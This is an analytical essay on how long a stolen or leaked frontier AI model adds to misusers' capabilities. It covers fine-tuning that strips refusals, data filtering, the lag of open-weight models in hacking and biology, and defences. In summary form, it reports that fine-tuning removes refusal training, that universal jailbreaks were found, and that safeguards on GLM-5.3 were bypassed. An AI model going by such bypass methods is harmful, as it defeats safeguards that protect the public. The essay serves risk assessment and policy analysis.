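If a thief keeps the file secret, it may never reach anyone else. How likely that is remains largely unknown, and public records are little help because a theft that stayed secret would not appear in them.

Leaked hacking tools offer a rough comparison. The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, secret for about five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, and a month later attackers used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world. The agency had strong reasons to keep the tool secret and was better at secrecy than most people who stole a model would be. Its failure doesn't mean that every such secret gets out, since the public hears only of the ones that do.

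If a stolen model had a 10 percent chance each year of spreading beyond its first holder, the chance that it had not spread would be 59 percent after five years and 35 percent after ten. At 2 percent a year, the figures would be 90 and 82 percent. Delaying the spread helps if equally capable open-weight models appear or defences improve in the meantime, because the spread then adds less risk. Delay does not protect against the first holder, who can use the model from the day of the theft.

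### Total losses and matters of degree

After a public leak, nobody can retrieve every copy of the model or stop all use of it with one decision. The developer also can't impose corrections on the people who matter most, those who intend harm, because they can keep the old version. The loss of observation is a matter of degree, since server companies and investigators may still see some of the use that the developer no longer can. The ease of finding a copy and the number of copies someone can run at once are also matters of degree. A secret theft puts the stolen copy just as completely outside the developer's control, but how many people will eventually use it is still open.

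The inequality *F*(*t*) ≥ *C* holds despite all of these objections, because *F*(*t*) is the greatest capability that any misuser can obtain. The same need not be true of *F*ₐ(*t*), the greatest capability available to a particular person or group *a* at time *t*. A takedown or a stricter hosting company can push *F*ₐ(*t*) back below *C* for an amateur who depended on an easy download or a rented server, but neither affects a group that has saved the file and owns a suitable server.

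## How a leaked model's usable capability changes over the years

A copy of a leaked model made in 2026 will contain the same weights in 2036. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that what the model can do for a user does not decline. An unchanged file doesn't guarantee this, because what users can do with the model also depends on further training, the tools they connect to it, their hardware and their own skill, all of which change.

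*C* is the model's usable capability on the day of the leak, although the argument treats it as fixed. Usable capability can rise afterwards because users will adopt better ways of running the model and can ignore worse ones. It falls only if users lose something the original setup needed, such as a working server or a person who knows how to operate it, or if the world changes so that the same answers become less useful.

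### Tools, other models and further training

Developers test a model with the tools available at the time, but its later users may have better ones. The software around a model, often called a scaffold, lets it search the web, run commands, keep track of a long job or pass parts of the job to other copies. This software is separate from the weights, so a scaffold written in 2028 for a newer model may also improve a model that leaked in 2026.

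Users can also combine models, giving the harmless-looking parts of a project to a newer commercial model and keeping the leaked one for the parts the commercial model would refuse. A better successor may therefore make a stolen model more useful to someone who can use both, although Nevo argued for premise 1 on the grounds that a better successor changes nothing for a person with a stolen model.

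The third way to add capability is further training. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, tries to measure in detail how much this can achieve. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also assumes that this attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of additional training. This reasonably describes a well-funded group with a stolen model, but not most individuals.

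Researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment it kept its score on a difficult science test. This training only made available knowledge that the weights already contained.

The researchers then tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they combined the web-browsing training with specialist material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored about one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. Zhang's figure quoted earlier reverses the order on the tacit knowledge test, but a one-point gap means little. On four outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was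 still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the researchers had created training material to address that weakness.

The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles stayed within the margin of error of its original score, and below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing gpt-oss's refusals gained nothing because it had never refused these tasks. It never tried the browser in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Most of its failures came from mismanaging its time, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking itself.

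Other methods, including training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

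OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It was generally the most capable in biology, and it beat DeepSeek R1 by three to five points on the outside tests. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, however, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably understated their abilities. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

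The study is good evidence for Nevo's view that fine-tuning removes a leaked model's refusal training, but weaker evidence that further training adds little else. The researchers acknowledged that better tools, or combining gpt-oss with other models, could have raised the scores. They were also limited to the methods of 2025. Their model failed at hacking mainly because it lacked general competence, but GLM-5.3 wrote working browser exploits in 2026, which suggests that open-weight models have since overcome much of that weakness. A model that leaked today would start from a higher level, regardless of how much further training could add.

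### Wider access through cheaper computing

Progress in computing and algorithms can give the leading developers better models or give more people access to a given level of capability. Pilz and colleagues call these the performance effect and the access effect. The distinction comes from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of data that training requires.

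Pilz and colleagues model the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on training compute as *p* = *f*ₜ(*i*), where *f*ₜ rises over time. As time passes, a fixed budget therefore buys better performance (the performance effect), and a fixed level of performance costs less (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

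Epoch AI estimates that, for recent general-purpose models, the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million in computing to reach would cost about $460,000 three years later, even at the same computing prices.

A leak gives people this entire saving at once, because the developer has already paid for the training. But they still have to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model available to everyone may not be accessible to everyone. The researchers calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in a compressed form and up to twelve in its original form. The chips alone would cost $200,000 to $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needs about $256,000 worth of a newer chip. People can avoid buying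 the chips by renting them.

These costs should fall. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that an AI chip's computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. If the price of a suitable server fell at the same rate, $256,000 worth of chips would cost $64,000 after four years and $8,000 after ten. However, Solaiman and colleagues warn that actual prices fluctuate heavily.

Smaller models have brought frontier performance to ordinary machines much faster. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag has held, models about as good as the best of early 2026 now run on one card. The lag may be somewhat longer in real use.

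The models in that comparison are separate ones with at most about 33 billion weights, so they do not make a much larger leaked model easier to run. People who have the leaked model can store each weight less precisely, remove some of the weights or use the model to train a smaller one, but each method can reduce performance. It may therefore take years longer before the leaked model itself can run on a home computer.

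Cheaper hardware raises *F*ₐ(*t*) for people who previously couldn't afford a server, and there are many more of them than well-funded groups. It does not raise *F*(*t*), the greatest capability available to any misuser, if a well-funded group could run the model from the start. If one group in a thousand could run the model in its first year and one in ten could a decade later, the number of possible misusers would have grown a hundredfold even if the model had not improved.

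### Out-of-date knowledge and missing support

A model's built-in knowledge stops at the end of its training. A model leaked in 2026 will lack built-in information about the programs a company is likely to use in 2031 and the flaws their makers have since repaired. This matters most in cybersecurity, because software changes constantly. Much of the relevant knowledge in biology has been stable for decades, so a model five years behind the literature could still explain why a standard procedure had failed.

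Users can also supply information the model lacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 was given published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before Firefox users had received the update containing them. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. It could work from the fixes whether or not its training had covered the flaws. The same approach should work with an older model as long as it can understand the new material. That will become harder as programming languages and security features change, but it probably won't become impossible all at once.

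Losing the developer's support is a more practical problem. A stolen model may arrive without instructions, and the code that ran it may depend on software that only the developer has. Solaiman and colleagues point out that code with missing libraries mostly can't be run. A thief who keeps the model secret has to solve these problems alone, but after a public leak, anyone who writes working software can share it, as programmers did for LLaMA within weeks. Once a setup works, it doesn't need updates. It will keep running on the same server until the server fails, and by then somebody may have adapted the model to newer machines.

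Running a very large model also takes skill, but good interfaces make it easier for people with little technical background. Solaiman and colleagues note that this includes malicious people. Skill is therefore a bigger obstacle in the first months after a leak than later, unless people lose interest in the model and stop maintaining its software, by which time they would probably have found something better.

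### Tacit knowledge and the skills a model preserves

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a dangerous technology can disappear even though its documents survive. They were answering the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics will always be in textbooks. Building nuclear weapons, they said, also takes tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words or diagrams. If the designers stopped work and died without training successors, that knowledge would die with them. A later generation could build the weapons again but would have to reinvent much of what the designers had known.

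Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, summarised the evidence. Before the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support to copy it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

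The Soviet case is hard to interpret because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was an enormous task in itself. But MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who had computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement, and the United States had only a few dozen people with full experience.

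Some evidence points the other way. Nautilus describes the secret Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They produced a design but did not have to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves allowed that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

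If this argument applied fully to AI, a leaked model could outlast the skills its users need, and its usable capability would fall. Whether that happens depends on how much of the skill is in the model. OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge has questions whose answers might require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field, and experts score 80 percent by consensus. But a written question can only cover what some expert has put into words, so a high score shows that a model has learned know-how that is hard to find, but not that it has learned know-how nobody can express.

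A second OpenAI test comes closer to measuring practical skill. Experts wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, introduced an error into each and described the result. The model had to identify the error. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did better on this test than the other open-weight models. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could diagnose a failure from a good description. A beginner may not notice the detail that matters, or may understand the advice but be unable to carry it out. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare such skills to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from written instructions.

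A model can nevertheless shorten the learning because, unlike a blueprint, it can answer questions about unexpected results after every failed attempt. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology had already helped to partly erode the barriers that tacit knowledge creates for biological weapons. A leaked model would continue that process. It would preserve whatever experts had put into words by the time it was trained, and its answers would remain available after those experts had died.

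The skills outside the model are also unlikely to disappear. Nuclear weapons design is a closed profession with few members, so a government could in principle let it die out, but *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a larger system of materials, skills and institutions. Many of the techniques relevant to biological weapons are also used in medicine and research, and universities teach them to new students every year, so no government could let them die out, or would want to. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model gives a novice everything needed to make a weapon, but it gives little reason to expect the model to become less useful over time.

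### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

A developer might avoid the problem by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Ordinary safety training does not keep this knowledge out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

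In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, including one trained on unfiltered data for comparison. For the others, an automatic filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

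The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general abilities showed no apparent loss.

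The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtering still substantially limited how much the models relearned. Earlier protections, which developers apply after the main training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Even training on unrelated text quickly undid the best of the earlier methods they tested, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

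O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this offers. Their attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps of such training could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the creators of the public test and its accompanying documents reported spending over $200,000 on them. That expense would slow a small group, but it is well within the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

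Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models performed well when given the summary. A different protection, which disrupts how a model internally processes dangerous material, made them much worse at using the summaries. But when the researchers combined further training with the summaries, all the protections failed.

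O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. This is convincing for a small model answering a question whose answer is on the page, but less so for a frontier model, which might combine many documents, identify what they leave out and explain how they apply to a particular failed experiment. The experiments do not settle this, because they used small models and tested knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a long task.

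A newer paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. With filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times more computation to learn medicine. But the filter has to be thorough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

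Filtering the training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data. Much of the skill of breaking into computers is ordinary programming and persistence, which a developer could not filter out without ruining the product.

Developers must also filter the training data before the leak, and if tests have shown a model to be hazardous, its developer either did not filter the data or did not filter it well enough. If a developer did filter well, a leak would set a low capability floor in the filtered subject, but the floor might not stay low. Users could raise the model's capability whenever they found the missing documents, and each new publication on the subject would give them more material.

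## When openly released models catch up with the leaked one

Premise 4 is that no equally dangerous model would have been available without the leak. This is the easiest premise to doubt, because developers keep publishing capable models.

To work out how far a leak brings the danger forward, let *F*₀(*t*) be the greatest hazardous capability that open-weight models would offer at time *t* without it. After a public leak of a model with capability *C*, people with suitable hardware can use whichever is better:

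*F*(*t*) = max(*F*₀(*t*), *C*)

Nobody can recall published weights either, so the capability of the best model openly released by time *t*, *F*₀(*t*), never falls. This is the capability floor without the leak. A leaked model with capability *C* raises the floor by *C* − *F*₀(*t*) until *F*₀(*t*) reaches *C*, and adds nothing afterwards.

*F*₀(*t*) covers only open-weight models, but people can also misuse closed ones. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who knows such a prompt has a partial substitute for a leaked model until the developer blocks the prompt. The formula therefore tends to overstate what a leak adds.

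### Four cases

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Suppose it is six months. How long a leaked model stays more capable than openly released ones then depends on when the leak happens and what other developers do.

| What leaks | When open-weight models match it | How long the leak adds capability |
|---|---|---|
| A public model, on the day of its release | Six months after the release | Six months |
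| The same model, four months later | Six months after the release | Two months |
| An unreleased model, six months ahead of the best public one | Twelve months after the leak | Twelve months |
| A model above a danger threshold at which all open-weight developers hold back | Never | Without end |

The twelve months in the third case are the six months until a public closed model reaches the same level, plus six more until an open-weight model does. This case matters because the leading companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and a capable thief would most want to steal those unreleased models.

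The first three cases differ more than their durations do. If open-weight models improve at a steady rate, the capability a leak adds is greatest on the first day and shrinks evenly to zero. The total added over time grows with the square of the duration, so the twelve-month leak adds four times as much as the six-month leak and 36 times as much as the two-month leak. But harm need not rise in the same proportion.

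For a particular harmful task, the leak may stop mattering earlier. If the task requires capability *T*, which may be well below *C*, the leak makes a difference only until *F*₀(*t*) reaches *T*. A leaked model far more capable than the task requires could therefore make the task possible only slightly sooner.

Other developers might also learn from the leaked model, for example by distilling it, and publish better models sooner. This would be an additional effect of the leak and could outlast the catch-up. It would not shorten the leak's contribution, because *F*₀(*t*) describes what those developers would have published without the leak.

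### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding how much earlier a closed model first matched the score of a leading open-weight model. The four-month average mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI, which uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. By that estimate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open models can handle.

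These averages hide a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, at about 152, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-5.5, from the same month as Kimi K2.6, scored 158. Taken literally, the range is consistent with any lag from zero to eight months. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors in the index affect all the models alike.

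The most detailed published comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, released in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically trained person with little security experience could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released openly in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

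The institute also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Together the two tests give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek did not get as far as GLM-5.2, and more attempts don't help much if a model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

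Two later estimates fall on either side of the midpoint of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on an index of hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on December 3.

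### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag drops only when somebody publishes a better open-weight model, an estimate made on the day of a major release will show a smaller lag than one made a month later.

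The lag also depends on the choice of index, and there was hardly any on another index from the same testing company. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that only one closed model scored higher on it than Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot announced that model in October.

The lag also varies between skills. AISI found a longer lag on the long network attack than on the short tasks, but considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) took this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on familiar problems but cope less well with unfamiliar ones. The same pattern appears outside hacking. When Epoch AI asked models to reason about photographs of half-assembled furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

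Easy or widely available tests can make the lag look too short. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview on nine tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 42 and 80 percent on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Scores near the top of a scale leave little room for the better model to show its advantage, and developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or not.

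A lag of three to four months is well supported for general ability but may be too short for demanding work. Four to seven months is a better estimate for hacking, so the table's six months is reasonable, if slightly cautious. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that customers can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which is the situation in the third case.

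### Equal scores and equal danger

*F*₀(*t*) reaches *C* only when an open-weight model can do the same dangerous things as the leaked one, and an average score is an imperfect guide to that. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and the most serious result is running code of the attacker's choice.

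*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average. An attacker who needs to take over a computer gains little from a model that can only crash the browser, so for this purpose Kimi K3 was much further behind the closed models than its score suggests.

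The results on the simulated network were less clear. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten more attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. For an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts, *F*₀(*t*) had therefore begun to reach this threshold by the end of July, long before open-weight models matched the best closed ones.

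That network is easier to attack than most real ones because it has no defenders, the attacker starts with access to it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself. They called their results preliminary, partly because they had run only a few tests.

### Why biology may have a different lag

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. There is much less published evidence on biology. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

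SaferAI, a non-profit, compared the models' abilities and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Such refusals can make a closed model look less capable than it is, which makes the lag look shorter. The government institutes reduced this problem by switching off some of the American models' safeguards for their capability tests, which an outside organisation usually can't do.

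The lag in biology could be shorter than the lag in hacking. Much of the relevant knowledge is old and published, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that some open-weight model was already close on most of the company's biology tests in 2025. The lag could also be longer, because developers have less commercial reason to offer the ability. Programming is one of the main things customers pay for, and models that improve at programming tend to improve at hacking. Far fewer customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer could leave that ability out without losing much business, for instance by filtering the training data. A four-month general lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a leaked model would remain the best one available for biological misuse.

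### If Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April 2026

Suppose someone had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it. Open-weight models have since caught up with it at hacking, so we can estimate how long the leak would have let attackers do more than they otherwise could.

The earliest plausible date for openly released models catching up is about the beginning of September, when the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, states that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In the results Willison quotes from it, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. If all attempts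 were independent and equally difficult, an attacker would need about 57 attempts with GLM-5.3 to have a 90 percent chance of success, and about 38 with Mythos Preview. The extra attempts would cost the attacker some money but hardly change what is possible.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up. Barry found a lag of six to seven months, which would put it level with closed models from early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview. Z.ai measured 54 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview, but the two organisations ran the test separately, so the three-point difference is weak evidence of a gap in capability.

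By November, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had found that the new Kimi model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. They did, and in December AISI judged that the lag had broadly held.

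A leak of Mythos Preview in April would therefore have added to attackers' capability for roughly five to seven months, or longer if the thief had taken the model before Anthropic announced it. This estimate covers only hacking. The leak could have kept adding to attackers' capability in biology if no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview there.

Those five to seven months were unusually important. Anthropic's partners used them to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the model had leaked, attackers could have used it to search the same software at the same time. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its restricted release as a success, and some of the flaws may not have been repaired. Still, the example shows that a leak can do serious harm even if it adds nothing permanent to what attackers can do.

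### Whether open-weight developers will hold back

A leaked Mythos Preview would have stopped adding capability because Z.ai and Moonshot published their models. If every open-weight developer had stopped short of Mythos Preview's level, the leak would still be adding capability today. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether developers will hold back when a model becomes dangerous enough.

Z.ai's record on safety is mixed. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but in November 2026 it co-authored the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in areas such as hacking or biology, and offering only restricted access to models with intermediate risk. Z.ai had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security companies test the model and, as *GLM-5.3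 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes, publishing the weights after two weeks.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, even though its hacking ability is close to that of a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. Either Z.ai judged the danger to be lower than Anthropic did, or it expected the benefit to defenders to make up for it. Z.ai would probably have to set its red line for hacking much lower to stop the release of a model like GLM-5.3.

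Companies also withhold weights for commercial reasons. Meta, whose LLaMA models did much to popularise open weights, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Such decisions are easy to reverse. Alibaba kept its Qwen 3.7 Max model closed in May 2026 but promised the weights of its successor in July. Willison cites the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the change. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

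Holding back works only if everyone capable of reaching the level does it, because *F*₀(*t*) depends on the least cautious of them. According to Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese developer had withheld its best models and nothing else had changed, the lag would have been at most about three months longer. Open models would have taken longer to catch up with a leaked one, but they would still have done so.

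The number of developers who have to hold back also grows as it gets cheaper to train a model to a given capability. A level that only a few companies can reach today may be within reach of many in five years. Voluntary restraint is therefore unlikely to last forever. It could last for many years in biology, where developers give up little by withholding a dangerous ability, and longer if governments required it by law. In hacking, restraint has so far delayed publication by weeks.

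The evidence from 2026 is against premise 4 for hacking. A leaked model would have had a real but temporary effect, and openly released models would soon have set the lasting capability floor. The premise is more plausible for biology because open-weight developers have better reasons to hold back and an easier way to do so.

An agreement among developers not to publish dangerous models makes it more important to keep the existing ones from being stolen. If no one holds back, even perfect security at a closed company keeps a capability from misusers for only a few months. A theft does more lasting damage when every developer holds back, because it can give misusers a capability they would otherwise have lacked for decades.

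## How far defences can reduce the harm

Premise 5 is that defences do not catch up with a leaked model. A leak fixes what the model can do, but the harm also depends on how many people try to misuse it, how often they succeed and how much damage each success causes, all of which can change after the leak.

The expected harm per year is roughly *A* × *q* × *L*, where *A* is the number of attempts, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* is the average loss from a success. With 20 attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and an average loss of $50 million per success, that is $100 million a year. If defenders halve all three numbers, the expected harm falls to $12.5 million a year, even though attackers still have the same model.

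### Adapting to a capability that nobody can withdraw

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Governments and developers can act early in the chain by not building a system or by restricting access to it. The paper distinguishes this from adaptation, which means reducing the damage while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. Once a model has leaked publicly, only adaptation is left. The paper cites leaks and theft as one reason not to rely on safeguards alone.

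Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which correspond roughly to lowering *A*, *q* and *L*. For example, international agreements to prosecute attackers could discourage some terrorists from launching a cyberattack on a power grid (avoidance). Grid operators could use AI to strengthen their networks and could warn one another about attacks (defence). Spare equipment and rapid repair plans would shorten any resulting blackout (remedy). Remedies are especially useful after a leak because they work even if nobody knows which model the attacker used or which flaw it found.

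The paper compares adaptation to the way Britain reduced pedestrian deaths over decades, partly through speed limits and safety campaigns. The framework helps identify possible defences, but it can't show that they would be ready in time.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner's essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* is about how much time defenders have. It starts from the falling cost of reaching any fixed level of capability. A government can watch the frontier by following a few very expensive models, but to keep a particular capability from terrorists, it has to control more and more people as that capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in a large plot of land are enough. Controls would have to become more intrusive even as they became less effective.

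Toner recommends treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when researchers can clearly forecast a capability and ends when that capability becomes widely available. Better forecasting and modest delays to open release both lengthen it.

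A public leak ends the buffer on the day it happens. If the model was still secret, the buffer may end before defenders know it has begun. Theft removes even the short warning that defenders got from Z.ai's two-week staged release of GLM-5.3, which the company also used to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

If defenders need *D* months to prepare and the buffer lasts *B* months, attackers have the capability for *D* − *B* months before the defence is ready, or for no time if *D* is smaller than *B*. In the table, defenders start work when the developer announces the model, and the model leaks one month later. In the first three rows, an open-weight model would have matched the model after five months even without the leak, roughly the interval that Fasano and colleagues give for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

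| Time the defence takes | Exposure without a leak | Exposure with a leak | Added by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 2 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 36 months | 31 months | 35 months | 4 months |
| 36 months, and no open-weight model would ever have matched the leaked one | None | 35 months | 35 months |

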